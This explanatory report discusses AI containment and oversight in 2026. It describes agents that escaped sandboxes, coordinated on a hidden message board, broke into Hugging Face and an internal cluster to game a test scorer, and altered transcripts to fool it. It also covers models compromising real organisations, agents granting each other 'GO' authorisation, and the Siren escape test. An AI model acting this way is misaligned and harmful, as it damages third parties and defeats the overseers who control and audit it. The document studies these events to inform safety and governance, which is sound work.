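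A government that halted development whenever misbehaviour rose would often do so unnecessarily. The percentages imply that about two-thirds of the futures that turn out well would also show raised misbehaviour at parity. Low observed misbehaviour would not guarantee a good outcome either, because for every good simulated path there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it.

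Sudden failures are easier to spot than gradual ones. If monitors catch only 10% of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate would jump from 0.5% to 5%, which would be hard to miss. Uncooperative systems would need time to develop better ways of hiding, so the rise would be visible for a while. If misbehaviour and evasion grew slowly together, there might be no visible rise.

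The proposed warning system has three zones. In the green zone, the risk is low and the measurements are working. In the orange zone, both are still true, but the safety margin is shrinking and people have to respond. In the red zone, the warning system no longer guarantees anything and might not detect that development has entered that zone. So people have to measure the problem and respond in less time than development takes to pass through the orange zone. The proposal also assumes that development starts in the green zone, which someone would have to establish by other means.

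EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* argues that even if AI systems tried to hide, people would still learn something from the measurements unless the hiding was perfect, and that they can re-examine old models with new tools. The tools keep improving, and an old model cannot learn new ways to hide from them. Suppose a model's first audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks, and later audits with better tools find 3.5%, then 4.5%, then 5%, and then no more. The true rate is probably about 5%, which would mean the first audit missed half of the misbehaviour.

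There is some evidence that auditing a model again with newer tools finds problems that earlier audits missed. Anthropic's model cards repeatedly give scores from Petri, a tool for auditing model behaviour, and the same models tend to score worse with newer versions of it. But Anthropic also changed the AI models that judge the results each time, and a stricter judge could worsen the scores without catching anything new. The scores also have not levelled off, so they do not yet show how much the first audits missed.

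This kind of audit is a good way to find out how much past tests missed, but the results come late, possibly after the old model has helped build several successors. It could also miss a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare chance to gain a lot, unless testers can recreate that chance. For this reason, EleutherAI wants developers to preserve old models along with the software and working conditions in which they ran. It also suggests using older, better-understood models for AI development instead of the newest ones, which would allow more time to audit models before they are used this way.

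### What employees reported in November 2026

People inside AI companies may recognise danger before any published measurement does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for their monitors.

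One researcher expected current methods to fail against models smarter than their overseers, because such models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These accounts are hard to weigh because the sources gave no measurements that outsiders could check, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. "Impossible to control" is also ambiguous, since a model that repeatedly breaks the rules of a test may still run on servers the company can switch off. The researcher's remark is a prediction about smarter models, and Mills notes that the internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

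Still, the sources were closer to the evidence than almost anyone else, and some of their colleagues had already said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of development. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean...* (2026) notes that the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

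OpenAI and Anthropic both told Axios they were prepared to go more slowly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and had said on 18 November that it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Some insiders favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies. That would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but people outside could take longer to recognise a danger. It would also do little about sabotage or escape during internal work. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

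Recognising a danger doesn't shorten the delay unless someone acts on it. After the report, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. But lawmakers have no clear point after which action would be too late, and the companies they would regulate hold the strongest evidence about the models.

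## How isolation and restricted access have performed

When people recognise a danger late, the limits already placed on the system have to contain it until they do. Developers have four main kinds of limit. Isolation separates a system from other computers, usually by running its actions in a sandbox, a virtual computer with few or no outside connections. Limited permissions give it only the files, tools and accounts that its task needs. Required approvals make it wait for a person or a separate program to approve certain steps. Physical cut-off means unplugging the hardware or its network connection, which works whatever the software is doing.

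All four make the system less useful. An agent without internet access cannot look anything up online, and an agent that needs a person's approval cannot finish the job overnight. Developers can nearly always make a sandbox tighter, so its strength depends partly on how much usefulness they are willing to give up.

### Is confinement cheap?

One writer argued in an online discussion that confinement has almost no drawbacks. Developers would train a system only on data that reveals nothing about people or their world, such as abstract mathematics, and run it without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness. The only outside signals left would be random hardware errors, from which the system could learn nothing useful. If this hardly affected performance, even selfish companies would have no reason to refuse.

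Critics replied that few people would want such a system. To design a faster computer chip, it would have to know how present-day factories work and what customers need. An unconfined system could also buy the land for a new factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits, while the confined one could help only with a few narrow calculations. The confined system's advocate conceded that this might be a big problem, but still wanted to find out how much such a system could do.

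The critics also pointed out that one careful team cannot stop another from building an unconfined system a year later. As more organisations run capable AI, some will be careless, and others will deliberately loosen their sandboxes because giving the AI more access helps them compete. Someone using AI to win an election or a war would benefit greatly from giving it current information about the world.

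OpenAI's sandboxes in early 2026 were a compromise between these positions. Some of its agents had to install software, so the company let them use an internal service that fetched software packages and could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the controls "balanced security and utility", given the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The agents later got out of the sandboxes through that service.

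### From a note in May to a breach in July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. That model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

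| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on the package service during training | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
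| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked known routes and restarted its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | No known response |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the attack |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
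| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Staff saw part of the problem in late May and again on 27 June and 5 July, so most of the delay came after the first warning sign had been seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

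Hugging Face was quicker to see that something was wrong, but could not tell who was responsible. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it from end to end, and it reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, the two companies found that they were investigating the same credentials.

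By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of the agents found the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on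 the board joined in.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool it. The effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

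Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and read many unredacted transcripts, so their account of the agents' behaviour is well supported. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes from the company itself, though it does not make the company look good.

OpenAI says that its current monitors of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was not running monitors on these tests at the time. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from the investigation, so the monitors might be less likely to catch the next unexpected incident. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless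 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The other breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. The review found three incidents across six runs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had compromised real systems at three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

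Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most runs may have offered no route to a real company, so this rate doesn't measure how often the models behaved well when they had the chance to do harm. According to Forkast, Opus 4.7 ran one of the tests four times, recognised each time that its target was a real company, and continued. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them on 27 July.

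Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In all four, a single copy of a model acted alone and did not try to hide, with no collective effort like the one at OpenAI. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic re-enacted the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with about 31–33% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world, but it still called their rates "concerning".

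Scientific American reported that a testing error at Meta also gave a model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw at another company. The UK AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access on purpose, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because Anthropic was searching for breaches of real organisations in a huge archive of tests, most of which had no internet access.

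In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) mentions a milder case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. Green also says that outside investigators keep finding traces of AI agents on public sites. The list of known cases is therefore probably incomplete.

The problem also continued after the July repairs. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the network controls and reached an outside chatbot. The company then paused training of that kind. Tests in October reached Epoch AI's website, and OpenAI made another disclosure in November.

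### Bad housekeeping or failing boundaries?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents found their own way out, while Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident. In his view, nobody was monitoring the systems in all of these cases. If he is right, developers mostly need to do ordinary security work properly.

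Much of the evidence supports him. Even at OpenAI, many separate jobs shared a single credential for the package service, and the company had left a publicly known flaw unpatched for weeks, according to Green. Anthropic searched recent internal tests that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find incorrect settings that models had used, though without compromising anything outside, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company has since added a program that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

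The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were less confident in ordinary security. Better controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The best evidence for this comes from early July, when OpenAI found the compromised service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and believed it was secure.

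The two readings are compatible, because better models turn more of the same mistakes into breaches. Suppose a company sets up 10,000 test environments and mistakenly leaves an exit in ten of them. If its model finds and uses 5% of those exits, the company can expect one breach for every two rounds of testing. If a later model uses 80% of them, the company can expect eight breaches per round, even though its staff are as careful as before. To get back to the old rate, the staff would have to make one-sixteenth as many mistakes.

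Extra layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If one fault can defeat all three, the combined failure rate could be as high as 10%. At OpenAI, agents used the package service both to exchange messages and to get out, so losing control of it undermined two kinds of isolation. The company has since called for several independent controls over each thing it wants to protect.

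Configuration mistakes caused most of the known incidents, and better security would have prevented or shortened every incident whose cause is public. But the OpenAI case shows that the standard for adequate security is changing quickly. A company may need to find unknown flaws in its own systems before its models do, which is much harder than checking that a test is offline.

### Why the harm stayed limited

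Nobody has reported serious lasting damage from any of these breaches, and Hugging Face contained the largest attack. Both facts count in favour of containment. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, because the company found the first three only when it reviewed records of past tests. Even at Hugging Face, the attack had already weakened considerably by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the stolen information had not helped with the scorer. A time limit on runs is a very simple constraint, but it may have mattered more than some of the sophisticated ones.

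The agents were also only trying to get a better score on a test, not to survive outside OpenAI. Some refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well the same defences would hold against a system trying to leave permanently.

Stopping the internal model completely took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It then found another, little-used version on its own computers, which nobody had been hiding, and shut it down on 29 July.

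Records of an incident can be unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had altered small parts to make a command look like something else. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and did not alter their written reasoning. A system that wanted to mislead human investigators could use the same skill. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

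### Would a model leave if it could?

Anthropic built a test called Siren to find out whether its models choose to cross a boundary when they easily can. It contains more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate, easy-to-find flaw. The model gets a routine maintenance task, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Outside is something useful, such as a password, an important file or an imitation of a website. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so a model that gets out cannot do real harm.

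The results depend heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Anthropic's announcement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), says the four newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios and misused the bait they found in 0.6–1.6%. Mythos 5.1 misused it in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* explains that misuse here means using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The 0.6–1.6% therefore leaves out cases where a model left the sandbox without misusing the bait.

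Models left the sandbox 68–96% less often when Anthropic described it and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed more access. The newest models then left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. Giving models a way to report the sandbox flaw also reduced departures, by 7 to 33 percentage points. These measures take little effort and hardly affect a system's usefulness, but they work only if the system is inclined to follow rules.

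Why the newest models did so much better is less clear. Anthropic had trained them not to cross boundaries, but it did not think this fully explained the result for Mythos 5.2. In 43–67% of scenarios, the newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. They may have behaved well partly because they suspected they were being tested. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not tell whether suspicion caused the caution or both came from training.

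Models' suspicion that they were being tested could also have made the results look worse. Infocity reports that Claude behaved more responsibly when it believed the situation was real, which fits Anthropic's re-enactment of the Mythos 5 incident. That would be reassuring only if models could reliably tell a test from reality, but in two of its four runs against a real company, Opus 4.7 decided that the company was part of the exercise.

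Anthropic says the Siren rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Growth in AI use could also offset even a large real improvement. A misuse rate of 1.6% is about one-sixteenth of 25.8%, so a company that ran 16 times as many agents in equally tempting situations would see about the same number of cases.

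Siren measures alignment, because it tests what a model does after the barrier has already failed. Better results mean fewer incidents while models can still be contained, but they do not change the capability level at which containment stops working. Anthropic's Darya Kaviani, who helped lead the work, expects models to keep getting better at finding unknown flaws. It will then matter increasingly whether they refrain from exploiting those flaws.

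### Safeguards against much more intelligent systems

RAND has suggested that existing safeguards might hold even against very intelligent systems. There is some reason to think so, because intelligence alone does not give a system a network connection or authority over a bank account. The claim is most convincing for a system like the offline theorem prover, and much less so for an agent assigned to do research. The agents that left OpenAI's sandbox were well short of superintelligence, and the company had already tested that sandbox.

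Required approvals might hold up better, if compulsory waits really do slow the most capable agents most. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tests this idea in a simulation. An agent searches for useful discoveries, some of which depend on earlier ones, by testing one idea at a time. In the main scenarios, there are nine useless ideas for every real one. The agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it deliberately picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

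β + (1 − β) × r

The superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9 and the ordinary agent 0.1. When a tenth of the ideas are productive, their chances of testing a productive one are 91% and 19%, so the superintelligent agent makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches a factor of nine but cannot exceed it, because each test takes both agents equally long.

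In the purely digital version, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. With ten checkpoints that required a long authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. If both agents spent the same total time waiting, that wait was about 3.2 times as long as the superintelligent agent's original search. The checkpoints would then make the superintelligent agent's project take about 4.2 times as long and the ordinary agent's about 1.4 times as long.

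Slow experiments caused even longer delays. An agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time in the digital version and 902 in a physical version, where each test took 100 times as long. People therefore have much more time to intervene when an AI system has to grow cells or build machines than when it only has to write software, as in hacking.

The simulation assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next. Its agents cannot invent a faster experiment, and they always wait at a checkpoint rather than forging an approval, persuading the person who grants it or finding another route. Given these assumptions, the result follows largely from arithmetic, because adding the same wait to a short job and a long one always reduces the ratio of the longer time to the shorter.

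One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Requiring approval restrains an agent only if other agents cannot grant it and the target system blocks unapproved actions.

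## Limits on chips, model copies and training

A company can make its own agents wait for approval, but it can't control other companies' agents, and its competitors' models are usually almost as capable. In spring 2026, the best generally available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Each of these companies can at least monitor its customers and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people may already have downloaded it.

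### How long until anyone can download it?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. In the earlier example, systems become impossible to contain 15 points after they become dangerous. With an 8-point gap, open-weight models would become dangerous when the best closed models were about halfway through the containable period. With a recognition delay of seven months, a dangerous open-weight model would be available three months before people acted on the first dangerous closed one.

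The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it comes from fewer tests.

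Later estimates are in a similar range. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found that open models were mostly two to six months behind at release, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind (Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes the method). But the gap is smallest on release day. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

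The true gap may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap if the outside companies that host open models for testers run them badly. Epoch AI's two figures are also hard to reconcile, since 8 points would take more than six months at 15 points a year.

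The lag could be much longer after a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skills. If open models keep following the trend four to seven months behind, they will match it 11 to 14 months after it appeared, between March and June 2027. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American government test found a similar gap for Kimi K3, which replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model.

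Astra is the most important case because OpenAI found that it had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 and restricted its hacking abilities. If open-weight models lag by the usual four to seven months, one with the same abilities and no such restrictions would arrive between January and April 2027.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable models. Once attackers have them, they can run them cheaply. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates,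 at roughly $1,000 each.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is strong for hospitals and other slow organisations, which would probably benefit little from a four-month warning.

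### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments could instead try to stop anyone from building dangerous models in the first place. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how they might do this:

1. Prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power.
2. Move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
3. Use monitoring built into the hardware to check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training.
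4. Track new chips so that only monitored data centres receive them.
5. Restrict research that would make the limit on training less effective.
6. Let other countries verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. The limit applies to training because training is much harder to hide than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model trained on 100,000 chips ran on eight, using it would take only 0.008% as many chips as training it. To contain a dangerous model that already existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even very small clusters.

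Deleting the model would not solve this problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the work over many chips and regularly save the model's current state. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Tamper-proof records would help, but a developer who secretly wanted to keep a copy could get round them much more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

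Barnett then lists, in four groups, 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware fails | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Someone gets round the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training lose their effect | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
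| Dangerous models exist | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can survive by itself | | |
| Restraint becomes politically impossible | | Society depends on AI; changes in the balance of power between states | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

All five of the pathways that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve either knowledge or software, which are easy to copy. Nobody can make researchers forget a better training method or be sure of collecting every copy of a model. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so governments could in principle find them again.

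The reversible pathways can still do permanent damage. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. For example, a government that refuses inspections can change its mind two years later, but by then someone may have trained a model that nobody can verifiably delete.

Governments could also cause some of these failures. A state that expected a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and few states would want foreign inspectors in a military data centre. The START treaties are an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

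This regime works best before the containable period begins. If Astra counts as catastrophically dangerous, limits on training would come too late to block the most important pathway. Governments would instead have to control who runs Astra and where its weights go. That is still feasible while the weights stay on OpenAI's computers, but it would become much harder once an open-weight equivalent existed.

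### How long small clusters stay harmless

Limits on training also weaken as algorithms improve, because each year developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs M times as much computing power as an unmonitored cluster can supply, and that need shrinks by a factor of r each year. The cluster can train the model after t years, where:

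t = log M / log r

If M is 100 and r is 3, the margin lasts about 4.2 years. The table also gives the result if someone links ten unmonitored clusters, which reduces M to 10, or if governments halve the permitted cluster size, which raises M to 200.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Margin of 100 | Ten clusters linked (margin of 10) | Cluster size halved (margin of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
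| Tenfold | 2 years | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 7 months | 1.3 years |

Linking clusters halves the time at every rate of progress. Tighter limits on cluster size help much less, especially when progress is fast. If progress is sixtyfold a year, halving the permitted size adds only two months, and governments would have to find and monitor many more clusters.

These figures assume steady progress, but a single invention can remove much of the margin at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 7.2. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, a similar invention would shorten the 4.2-year margin by 1.8 years.

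For this reason, Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could interview the relatively few people able to advance the field and check what those people were working on. This would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, since a model running on a modest number of chips might find the next efficiency gain without human researchers.

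### A treaty or a threat of sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, has drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Barnett co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the same plan.

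Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, 66 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

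Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but training would use half of that or less. At half speed, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the threshold of 10²² operations, four years to reach 10²⁴ and 16 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years they could train a model as good as R1 in seven months. The cap would therefore hold by itself for a while, but over a longer period it would depend on the limits on research.

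Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring worked well enough. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of prohibited research. If a country or group openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go further if these failed.

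Scher and colleagues give a good reason for involving every country in a pause. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Both are rough estimates of when others would reach today's frontier, which could still be far from superintelligence.

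They want the halt to last until alignment research has a years-long record of success, which could take decades. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the US lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also concede that leaving chips in use gives a head start to any government that abandons the treaty. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much more time to respond.

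*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats to restrain states, an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction and modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if necessary, with physical strikes on its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

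Deterrence does not require rivals to trust each other or admit inspectors. It also suits a world in which models are trained in data centres large enough for satellites to see. But rivals would have to recognise a dangerous project in time, and they would probably disagree about when it had gone too far. Destroying a data centre also leaves copies of a model stored elsewhere intact. Deterrence could delay the next dangerous model, but it would contain an existing one only if rivals could reach every computer that ran it.

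Barnett thinks a treaty would also need a credible threat, and that leaders might be unwilling to carry it out. However, leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible for economic sanctions, but much less certain for an attack on a nuclear power's data centres, which could start a war that would make any agreement impossible.

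### What governments had adopted by late 2026

The measures in force are much weaker than either proposal. The EU's AI Act probably contains the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, fine them, evaluate their models and order a model's withdrawal from the European market. Such an order could cut European customers off from a dangerous closed model, but it would not stop a US company from training the model or using it internally. It also would not remove copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

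State laws in California and New York mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws could shorten the recognition delay, but reporting a dangerous capability does not restrain the system that has it. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Next Web reported that an earlier voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking skills of closed models did not cover open ones.

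The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. An alert could help if an escaped system reached computers in the other country, but the dialogue does not limit what either country may train.

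Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Even if both sides keep to it, it covers only military decisions, not the research agents that have broken out of company sandboxes.

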